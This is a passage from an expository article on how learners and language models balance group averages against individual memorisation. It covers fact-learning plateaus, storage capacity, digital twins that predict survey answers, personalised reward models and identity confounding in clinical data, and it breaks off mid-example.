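learning rate for group means = (M + 1)/N

learning rate for individual deviations = 1/N

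The inverse of each rate is a time constant, the time an error takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. The table gives time constants for three groups, in units of 1/η steps. With a step size of η = 0.01, a value of 3 means 300 steps.

| Population size | Members per group | Group means | Individual deviations | Individual deviations, counted in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2.7 | 30 | 1 |
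| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 300 | 1 |
| 600 | 200 | 3.0 | 600 | 1 |

The group means take about as long to learn in a population of 600 as in one of 30, while the individuals take 20 times as long. These rates are the eigenvalues from the learned-first view, worked out for the simplest case. Individuals take longer because the model trains on each person less often in a larger population, so the growth disappears when time is counted in passes through the data, as the last column shows.

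This depends on updating the weights after each person. A model that averages over the whole population before each update needs just as many updates, and each one requires a full pass over the data. A much larger step size would not solve the problem, because the group weights would overshoot.

The delay matters most for minority members. Suppose about two in three members of a group sell wood, coded as 1, and the rest sell stone, coded as −1. Once the model has learned the group mean of 1/3, its prediction for a stone seller has to fall from 1/3 to below zero before "stone" becomes the best guess. This takes about 0.29N units of time, or 86 for 300 people and 173 for 600. If the traders started adapting to the model's guesses after 100 units, the model would already guess "stone" for the stone sellers in the smaller population but still guess "wood" for those in the larger one. This could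 be why stereotyping grew with the number of traders in Gelpí and colleagues' market.

### Fictional biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found similar growth in the number of training steps a language model needs to learn individuals. They generated fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. Each biography gives the attributes in random order, each in its own sentence built from one of 25 templates. The name always comes before the attribute, so a network that predicts the text from left to right must remember the person to get the attribute right.

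For each person, the researchers used 20 of the templates in training and kept five for testing. The network therefore had to recall the fact in a sentence it had not been trained on for that person, and could not just repeat a memorised one.

They compared the network's loss with a "no-knowledge baseline", the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the overall distribution of each attribute but nothing about any individual. This is a group baseline that treats the whole population as one group. Such a predictor is very inaccurate because the researchers drew the values evenly from long lists. A guess at someone's university, for example, has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

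Training went through three phases:

1. The network quickly learned the overall distribution of each attribute and reached the baseline.
2. Its loss stayed at the baseline, and its accuracy on individuals stayed near zero.
3. It began to learn which attributes belonged to which person, and its accuracy rose.

The second phase, the plateau, lengthened almost in proportion to the population in tests with 4,000 to 256,000 people. It therefore ended after a roughly constant number of biographies per person, which agrees with the linear calculation. Each step used 128 biographies, so a run of 16,000 steps contained about two million, or 512 per person in the smallest population but only eight in the largest.

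In the linear model, individual learning is slow but starts with the first example, so the calculation does not predict a standstill. The researchers suggest that the network stalls because it either gets stuck in a flat region of the loss or has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. They take the almost linear growth as support for the second explanation. The three phases also appeared in networks with 163 million and 400 million parameters, instead of the usual 44 million, and in one that used recurrence instead of attention.

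### What the network builds during the plateau

Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word affects the current prediction. Zucchet and colleagues draw on an account of factual recall in which an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name, the middle layers use the name to look up stored facts, and a late attention layer selects the fact needed for the prediction. Until the late layer works properly, the error on a word such as "Shanghai" spreads across the whole sentence. Little of it reaches the name, so the middle layers get only a weak signal about which person to connect with Shanghai.

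The researchers tested this by saving copies of a network at different points in its training. They restarted training from the original settings, but throughout the new run they replaced the network's attention patterns with those of one saved copy. The later in the plateau the copy came from, the faster the new network learned. When the copy came from after the plateau, the new network learned without a plateau.

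Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. The network then attended mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, which are all it needs to reach the baseline, and little to the names. Learning the general pattern first therefore slowed the learning of individuals, as the learned-first view predicts. The slowdown was temporary, and the network later learned the individuals.

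The new network in this experiment had no plateau, even though it had as many people to learn as the original. Much of the extra time needed for large populations must therefore go into building a way to look people up, which takes longer when each person appears less often. The network has to build this mechanism only once because it works for everyone.

### Showing some people more often

If the lookup machinery is shared, a network could learn it from a few people it sees often and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the probability of choosing the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). Everyone is equally likely when α is 0, and the imbalance grows with α. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. At 0.7, the most frequent 1% of a population of 64,000 would appear in about 23% of the biographies.

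More imbalance than that lengthened the plateau, probably because the network overfitted to the few people it saw most. Any imbalance also slows the third phase, in which the rarest people hold back the average. The best fixed distribution was therefore more uneven for large populations and short training runs, where the plateau takes up more of training.

A warm-up avoids this trade-off by training on a subset of people first and on everyone equally later. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, a network trained this way recalled 94.92% of attributes. A network trained on only 83,000 people throughout recalled 97.72% of their attributes, but that is just 63.26% of the attributes of all 128,000. The warm-up network saw about 16 biographies per person on average, so a better order of training reduced the passes over the data needed as well as the steps.

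Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already found a similar benefit in *Physics of Language Models*, using the fictional biographies that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Training a network on varied biographies of a group of "celebrities" made it better at answering questions about other people, whose biographies were not varied. A group cue can instead hinder learning about individuals if it leads the network to stop attending to names.

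### Strangers and newcomers

As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' networks began to learn individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in their training data. They assigned high probabilities to wrong attributes, and their loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline. A predictor that followed the statistical argument would have used the population's distribution instead. The networks were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so their confidence gave some indication of which group a person belonged to.

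When new people were added later and training continued on them alone, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the network had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns remained stable, and a small network without attention forgot in much the same way, so the damage seems to be in the stored facts. In a population with turnover, adding someone new therefore also requires relearning some of the people already known.

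### Storage per person

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many parameters such facts take up. They trained networks on up to 20 million fictional people and calculated the smallest amount of information that could account for each network's accuracy. Networks of very different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures.

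The attributes of one person in this dataset amount to 47.6 bits. A network that can also produce the names has to store which ones are in use. With 160 million possible names and N people, this adds log₂(160,000,000/N) bits per person. For a million people, that is another 7.3 bits each, which brings the total for the whole population to about 55 million bits.

Other studies report different capacities, partly because they define capacity differently. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random strings. These contain no patterns, so any reduction in the space needed to encode them had to come from memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 bits per parameter. The table applies each figure to the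 million people.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 15 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 27 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 55 million |
| Random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 70 million |

Halving the number of parameters from 55 million to 27 million means the model needs ten times as many exposures to learn a million people, or a billion biographies instead of 100 million. Storage also becomes less efficient when the facts are mixed with useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, which would raise the requirement for a million people to about 1.1 billion parameters. At 1,000 exposures, capacity fell by a factor of only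 1.3.

All the figures in the table imply that storage grows almost in proportion to the population, which can become a limit for large collections of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes over the data.

In the experiments where learners stayed near the group baseline, the amount of information to learn was far below any such capacity limit. Each person's attributes in Zucchet and colleagues' data come to about 59 bits, so 256,000 people need about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, their network could hold 88 million. The plateau therefore occurred because the network needed more training examples, not because it was full.

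The same is true of the simulated market. The decider guesses using a network with about 18,000 parameters, and recording whether each of 600 traders sells wood or stone takes at most 600 bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the network could store this 30 times over. The capacity figures come from a different kind of network, but they would have to be far too high for this one before a lack of storage could explain the decider's errors.

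A group cue also saves little storage for a learner that goes on to learn every individual. Suppose there are two mirrored groups of traders, each with a different typical good that two in three members sell. A trader's good then carries 1 bit of information if the learner doesn't know the group and 0.92 bits if it does, a saving of 8%. If 95% of each group sold the typical good, the saving would be 71%. In mixed groups, a learner saves a lot of memory only by not learning the exceptions.

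### The price of forgetting people seen once

In most real data, a few individuals appear often and many appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated what a learner loses by not fitting the rare ones. His theory concerns subpopulations, such as unusual kinds of bird within the class "bird", but a subpopulation can also be one person whom the learner meets repeatedly. If the learner cannot work out the right answer for them from other examples, then

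error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × number of people seen once whom the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the expected share of future cases that will concern a person who has appeared exactly once in the training data, averaged over possible datasets. Some of these people will never return, and others will return fairly often. The learner cannot tell which from a single appearance, so the most accurate strategy is to remember them all.

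Feldman gives an example with 50,000 observations drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the observations are singletons, meaning that no other observation comes from the same subpopulation. Failing to fit one singleton adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the error, and he estimates that failing to fit all of them adds around 7 percentage points.

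Forgetting a person adds less error when one observation is poor evidence about them. Feldman multiplies the added error by the margin by which the observed answer is more likely than the alternatives. In the earlier example of traders who bring their usual good nine days in ten, seeing a trader bring stone once lowered the chance of wood to 25%. The margin is 75% minus 25%, or 50%, so forgetting that trader adds half as much error as in the noiseless case. For traders who bring wood on about half of all days, one visit is very weak evidence, and forgetting it adds almost no error.

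To answer accurately, a learner may also have to store a lot of irrelevant information. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) analysed tasks in which each example has d yes-or-no features. Only a few of these features identify the example's subpopulation, and they differ from one subpopulation to another. A learner that has seen only one example from a subpopulation cannot tell which features those are. They proved that for n examples, every nearly optimal learner has to store an amount of information proportional to nd, most of it irrelevant to the task.

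A learner can store less about a person or subpopulation when it sees more examples of them, because it finds out which details matter. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved that if a cluster's examples scatter around its centre in a bell curve, the irrelevant information a learner must store about the cluster falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from that cluster. With 1,000 features and constant factors left out, that is 1,000 bits after one example and 40 after 25. For the yes-or-no features in the earlier paper, the requirement falls about fourfold with each further example.

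### When more individuals lead to a general method

A learner can apply a group rule or store facts about individuals. If it can see a person's recent record, it can instead learn a general method for judging anyone from their record, without storing anything permanent about them. Research on language models suggests that learners are more likely to adopt this method when the population is larger.

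In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small prediction problems, each with its own hidden weights. Each input contained solved examples of one problem, followed by an unsolved one. When training included few distinct problems, the networks treated every new problem as one of those and did badly on unfamiliar ones. Above a threshold number of problems, they estimated the weights from the solved examples. Their answers then resembled those of ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero much as partial pooling shrinks them towards a group mean.

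If each problem stands for a person, a network trained on few people tries to match a newcomer to someone from its training, while one trained on many infers what the newcomer is like. The number of people at which this change happens could depend on limited storage or limited training time. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) argues that it depends on training time. In the paper's small network, the parts that memorise and the parts that generalise learn largely independently, and whichever learns faster determines what the network does. Memorising takes longer as the number of problems grows, so above some number the network generalises instead.

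Morris and colleagues, by contrast, link the change to storage limits. Their networks memorised ordinary text until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. But the researchers trained them for a million steps on large batches, so learning speed was less likely to be the limit.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the two ideas by modelling training as a trade-off between a strategy's fit to the data and its complexity. A network may start with the general method and later switch to memorising, and they found that the time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of problems. This growth is steeper than in the linear calculation, presumably because the general method already predicts well and leaves little error to drive memorisation.

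The decider in the simulated market could not use such a method because it had no access to past sales. The players in the boat race needed one but failed to learn it. A small population is unlikely to be the reason, because although each training community had only 20 bots, the changing badges made the same bots look like new individuals.

### Shared dimensions

People's behaviour is usually more predictable than the fictional biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, where knowing someone's university doesn't help predict their birthplace. Even in those biographies, someone's employer always determines the city where they work. If each person's city were instead chosen independently from 200 possibilities, storing it would take 7.6 bits per person, or 7.6 million bits for a million people. Storing one city for each of the 263 employers takes about 2,000 bits.

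The same saving is possible when the connections are less strict. Suppose that people differ along k dimensions, such as how much they value price, quality and speed. Their behaviour in a given situation is then

behaviour = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

where the u values describe the person and the v values describe the situation. For N people and J situations, a separate record of every combination takes NJ numbers, while the shared dimensions take k(N + J). With a million people, 1,000 situations and ten dimensions, that is about 10 million numbers instead of a billion.

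Describing a new person now takes ten numbers instead of 1,000. If behaviour were free of chance and the learner already knew the dimensions, ten suitably different observations would be enough to find those numbers. With noise, the learner needs more observations, but it still doesn't have to watch the person in every situation. The storage and training examples required still grow with the population, but much more slowly. Observations of everyone help the learner estimate the v values, so it should learn them early, as it does group means. Whether this description is accurate enough to predict real people's preferences is an empirical question.

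A group label is an extreme case of this compression because it stores one label per person and no differences within groups. A few continuous dimensions can separate members of the same group with little extra storage, but they may not capture what makes some people unusual. Suppose 1,000 people in the population of a million differ from everyone else in a way that none of the ten dimensions captures. An eleventh dimension would add about a million numbers, one for each person, and nearly all would be close to zero. Storing 100 exceptions for each of the 1,000 people would take only 100,000 numbers, but the learner would have to learn those exceptions from each person's own record.

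## How much individual data improves predictions about a person

A record of someone's past behaviour is worth learning only if it helps predict what that person will do next. Language models have made it easier to test whether it does. A digital twin is a language model given a person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers can compare its answers with the person's own, and with those of a model given only the person's demographics.

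### Nineteen studies with digital twins

One of the most extensive tests builds on *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 US adults' answers to 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities, economic choices and purchases. Answering them took each person almost two and a half hours. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

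For each participant, the researchers put all the earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt of the language model GPT-4.1. They ran the same model with only 14 demographic facts, including age, income, religion and political party, and again with no personal information. They measured accuracy on each question as

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − predicted answer| / range of the scale

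If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Another measure is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions, calculated for each outcome and then averaged over the outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
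| All earlier answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score as high as 0.629 because this measure gives partial credit for near misses. The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and its predictions varied with the version.

Giving a language model hundreds of answers about a person raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers by about a third, but the correlation remained weak. Changing the model or its settings made little difference, and the alternatives included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the original dataset. The best version had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Correlations were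 higher for questions about cognitive skills and personality, and lower for questions about politics or where one answer was more socially desirable.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

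The actual results for this question were similar. Full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A short calculation shows how general the problem is. Let r be the correlation between predictions and answers, and let k be the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions divided by the spread of people's answers. If the two have the same average, then

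squared error / variance of people's answers = 1 + k² − 2rk

Predicting the average for everyone gives a k of 0 and a ratio of 1. With a correlation of 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.96 when k is 0.2, returns to 1 when k is 0.4, and rises to 1.6 when k is 1, meaning the predictions vary as much as people do. A twin that captures some real individual differences can therefore be less accurate than a constant guess if it exaggerates them.

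The lowest possible ratio is 1 − r², so even with ideal scaling, the average correlations of 0.145 and 0.197 could reduce squared error by only about 2% and 4%. Peng and colleagues measured absolute error, for which the exact figures differ but the trade-off is similar. Their twins' average answers were also typically about a third of a standard deviation from people's averages, which adds to the error without affecting the correlation.

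The right measure depends on how the predictions will be used. A shop choosing which half of its customers should get a catalogue needs a good ranking. Someone who wants to know whether a particular customer would pay $20 also needs the predicted amount to be accurate.

### Insufficient individuation and stereotyping

Peng and colleagues also compared the twins' answers with those of the less informed models. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average distances were:

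- 0.252 between a twin and its own human
- 0.175 between a twin and the model with no personal information
- 0.132 between a twin and the model with only demographics

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues identify two problems with the twins. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to the underlying model's usual answers. The other is stereotyping, meaning that the twins' departures from those answers mostly follow demographics.

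Even a good predictor would show some of the pattern in these distances. People's answers include an element of chance that no twin can reproduce. When Toubia and colleagues repeated some of their tasks two weeks later, participants' new answers were an average distance of 0.18 from their old ones. The three sets of predictions, by contrast, come from the same model and share its tendencies. Low variation can also make predictions more accurate. In the formula above, squared error is lowest when k equals r, so a twin with a correlation of 0.2 should vary only a fifth as much as people do. The same shrinkage makes partial pooling accurate. Low variation becomes a problem when researchers use twins to stand in for a population, because the twins will then understate how many people hold unusual views.

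The stronger evidence for stereotyping is that predictions from full records were almost exactly as accurate as predictions from demographics alone. This still doesn't establish a shortcut, meaning more reliance on the group than the best possible predictor would show, because nobody knows how accurate that predictor would be with the same 500 answers. A personality test, for example, may contain little information about someone's opinion of hiring algorithms.

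### Where individual data helped more

Other studies have found much larger gains. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a voice AI interview 1,052 US adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 language model, to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the person's answer to each question the model had to predict, and removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another.

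| Prediction based on | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added only about one point to the group baseline, while the interview and survey answers together added more than 13. The researchers also repeated two of Peng and colleagues' tests. The demographic simulations matched a simulation given no information about the person more often (75%) than they matched the person (61%). Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. They also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a prediction from that person's demographics.

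The gains did not extend to the economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the sample average for everyone.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three fairly small language models up to 766 of a person's answers from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and had them predict 183 others. They did this for 500 people. One model, Qwen 3, had typical results. Its accuracy was about 0.65 without personal information, 0.706 with 38 demographic facts, and 0.762 with all 766 answers. Between the last two conditions, the correlation across people rose from 0.265 to 0.504. The best correlation in the study was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found.

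Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey contains more information that distinguishes individuals. The choice of questions probably also contributed. They split one survey's questions at random, so the held-out questions covered the same areas of life as the answers in the prompt. Fewer than 4% of the held-out questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many were about migration, housing or employment, where one answer often limits what another can be. For example, someone who rents their home is unlikely to be repaying a mortgage on it. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, often with unfamiliar material, which is a harder test of whether a record generalises.

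The format of the data also affected accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared the original questions and answers with a written summary. The summary lost the strength of one woman's answer by turning "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, into a statement that she does not get annoyed when others take her attention away. With all the data available, every model was more accurate with the original answers than with summaries, by as much as 9.8 percentage points. In Park and colleagues' study, however, bullet-point summaries of the interviews gave 68.7% exact matches, close to the 69.4% for full transcripts.

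### Correlating across questions or across people

A model's predictions can correlate highly with people's answers even if the model has no information that distinguishes one person from another. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate how much they like three activities, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model makes the same predictions for both.

| | Holidays | Cooking | Tax forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 1 |
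| Ben | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Prediction for both | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Across the three questions, the predictions have a correlation of about 0.97 with Ann's answers and about 0.98 with Ben's, because nearly everyone prefers holidays to tax forms. But the predictions for any one question are the same for everyone, so they can't be used to tell whether Ann or Ben likes cooking more. Researchers usually count the correlation across people as zero in this case.

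Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work correlated answers across questions for each participant, so its high values are not comparable with Peng and colleagues' average of 0.197, which is a correlation across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the Twin-2K-500 tasks with several newer models. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. Correlations across questions were medium to large and clearly better than random.

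The same effect may explain some of the personality results in Park and colleagues' current version. Their demographic simulation correlated at 0.73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, but its average error of 0.65 points was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample average. People tend to rate themselves higher on some traits than others. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, for example, the average was 4.00 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism. A model can match this typical pattern without telling people apart. Interviews and surveys lowered the error to 0.47, which is better evidence of individuation than the rise in the correlation to 0.86.

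### Scoring against a person's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so many studies divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which participants reproduce their own answers:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the model / test–retest accuracy of the person

In Toubia and colleagues' study, the twins' accuracy was 71.72% and participants' own accuracy two weeks later was 81.72%, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. Random guessing was 59.17% accurate, or 72% after normalisation, so most of the score requires no knowledge of the participants.

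A more informative measure is how much a model closes the gap between a simple baseline and the person's own consistency. Toubia and colleagues' twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and that consistency. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on demographics had a normalised accuracy of 76%, and those based on full self-reports had 92%. But when the baseline is the most common answer in the sample, demographics close only 5% of the gap and full self-reports close 67%.

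A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, with chance deciding each time. Two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the person's consistency, is about 110%. This is possible because the person's second answer contains random error that a good prediction can avoid.

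For correlations, there is a standard correction that takes account of unreliability on both sides:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the person × reliability of the model)

Park and colleagues report a reliability of 0.76 for people's answers to General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, measured as the correlation between two rounds of answers. Correcting for this imperfect reliability raises the correlation between the fullest simulations and participants from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the simulations capture people's stable opinions, while the uncorrected figure measures how well they predict people's actual answers.

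### Predicting how individual people rate texts

Digital twins usually receive a person's record in the prompt. A model can also learn about individuals during training, as the decider in the simulated market did. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with annotators, the people who label texts for training and evaluating language models. Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive or an email is polite, and the researchers wanted to predict each annotator's rating.

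Researchers combined five datasets with about 147,000 ratings by more than 2,600 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an identity number, and all of these together. The identity number carried no information about the annotator, so the model had to learn what each annotator was like from their ratings. It had about 240 training ratings per annotator for chatbot safety and about 30 to 35 for each of the other four tasks.

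When the same annotators rated new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat in all five tasks, but identity numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identity numbers made no substantial difference. The model's score was its F1 averaged over the possible ratings. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of a rating that are correct with the share of true cases of that rating that it finds. Averaging this way gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, so a model cannot score well by always predicting the most common rating.

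Neither demographics nor identity numbers noticeably improved predictions for annotators who had not appeared in training. Identity numbers could not have helped, because the model had learned nothing about the new ones. The result for demographics is more surprising, because a model that had learned how older and younger people differ in what they find offensive should have been able to apply this to new annotators.

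Orlikowski and colleagues found an explanation by separating annotators with a unique combination of demographics from those who shared a common one. Demographics improved predictions mostly for the unique annotators. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, her demographics identify her as well as an ID number would. The model was using group labels to memorise individuals. A gain from adding demographics is therefore evidence that a model has learned about groups only if the gain also appears for people who were not in the training data.

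The result may depend on the data and the model's design. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023. In that study, predictions were better with demographics than with the text alone, and worse with identity numbers.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern in group averages holds for each individual. Suppose older annotators rate a comment 0.3 points more offensive on average than younger ones, and ratings within each age group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With enough annotators, we can be almost certain that the averages differ. Yet a randomly chosen older annotator will find the comment more offensive than a randomly chosen younger one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

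A relationship between groups can reverse within them. Regions with more doctors per person might have more illness on average because their residents are older, while within each region the people who live closer to a doctor are healthier. A learner with only regional averages would wrongly conclude that living near a doctor makes a person less healthy.

Statistical discrimination does not have to involve this fallacy, as long as the employer does not expect every individual to match the group average.

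### Personalised reward models

Orlikowski and colleagues built their models the same way as many reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model scores possible answers and usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A chatbot trained with one shared reward model learns to please the average user. A personalised reward model also takes into account who the user is.

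The benefit of personalisation depends on the number of comparisons from each user. Suppose that 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and that everyone chooses according to their preference in 80% of comparisons. A shared model always predicts the short answer. A personalised model uses these percentages and each user's earlier choices to infer which length that user is more likely to prefer.

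| Comparisons from the user | Majority members | Minority members | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 9 | 79% | 79% | 79% |

A single comparison improves overall accuracy, but only because predictions about minority members improve. Accuracy for majority members drops at first, since the personalised model sometimes treats a chance choice as a real preference, and returns to nearly 80% only after several more comparisons.

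The model in this example learns quickly because it starts with the assumption that users differ in the length they prefer, so it only has to infer which kind of user it has. A separate model trained from scratch for each user would first have to learn that length matters, which would take many more comparisons. Real preferences vary in more ways than length. A practical design is to learn from all users which differences matter, then describe each new user with a few numbers, like the shared dimensions in the previous section.

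### When individual data pays

The table compares predictions from demographics with predictions from much fuller records.

| Task | Group only | Individual data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies, Peng and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.748 | Accuracy with partial credit |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.197 | Correlation across people |
| General Social Survey, Park and colleagues | 60.4% | 72.8% | Exact matches |
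| General Social Survey after training, Park and colleagues | 62.2% | 75.2% | Exact matches |
| Personality, Park and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.47 | Average error, 1–5 scale (lower is better) |
| Economic games, Park and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.29 | Average error, 0–1 scale (lower is better) |
| German panel (Qwen 3), Kinzinger and Hartmann | 0.706 | 0.762 | Accuracy with partial credit |
| German panel (Qwen 3), Kinzinger and Hartmann | 0.265 | 0.504 | Correlation across people |

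Individual data can only help where people in the same group differ. Kinzinger and Hartmann split their questions into thirds by how well the model did without personal information. Moving from demographics to full records raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third but only 2.2 on the easiest, where it was already around 90%. An average over all questions can therefore hide a large benefit on the questions where people disagree.

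The past data also has to be relevant to the new question. Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions from different parts of people's records. Answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full records, and sometimes better, while demographics did worse. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. They seem to have contained no comparable information for the economic games.

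A learner may not need much individual data if the data is relevant. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the share of exact matches fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. In the German results, small amounts helped less. The first 182 questions beyond demographics left average accuracy unchanged, and most of the improvement came from the next 364. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random, perhaps because those questions were not necessarily related to the ones the model had to predict.

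Training can increase the benefit of individual data, depending on what the model trains on. Park and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B both the interviews and the survey answers, and it matched 69.0% of answers. After training on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions, it matched 75.2% for people it had not seen before. With the same training but only demographics, it matched 62.2%. Part of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common, but the 13-point difference between the two trained models must come from the fuller records.

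Less targeted training did not help. Toubia and colleagues trained a model on 500 examples from their dataset, and it scored 69.61%, compared with 71.72% for the best version of the same model without training. Training may have helped Park and colleagues' model because it could learn how each part of a record relates to the exact questions it would be asked. It could then apply those relationships to a new person's record, which a model that has only learned to recognise identity numbers cannot do.

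## When memorising individuals is the shortcut

Learning to recognise particular people doesn't help a model make predictions about new people, such as the unfamiliar annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' study. If a model is supposed to diagnose new patients, recognising individuals is the shortcut, and the intended rule is a pattern that holds across people.

Medical data make this shortcut easy to learn, because a patient often contributes many recordings that all carry the same diagnosis. A network that recognises a patient's voice can repeat the diagnosis paired with it in training, without having learned how the disease affects speech. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*.

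### A model that only recognises people

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of four people, each of whom always walks at the same speed.

| Person | Walking speed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m/s | Healthy |
| B | 0.6 m/s | Parkinson's |
| C | 0.4 m/s | Healthy |
| D | 0.2 m/s | Parkinson's |

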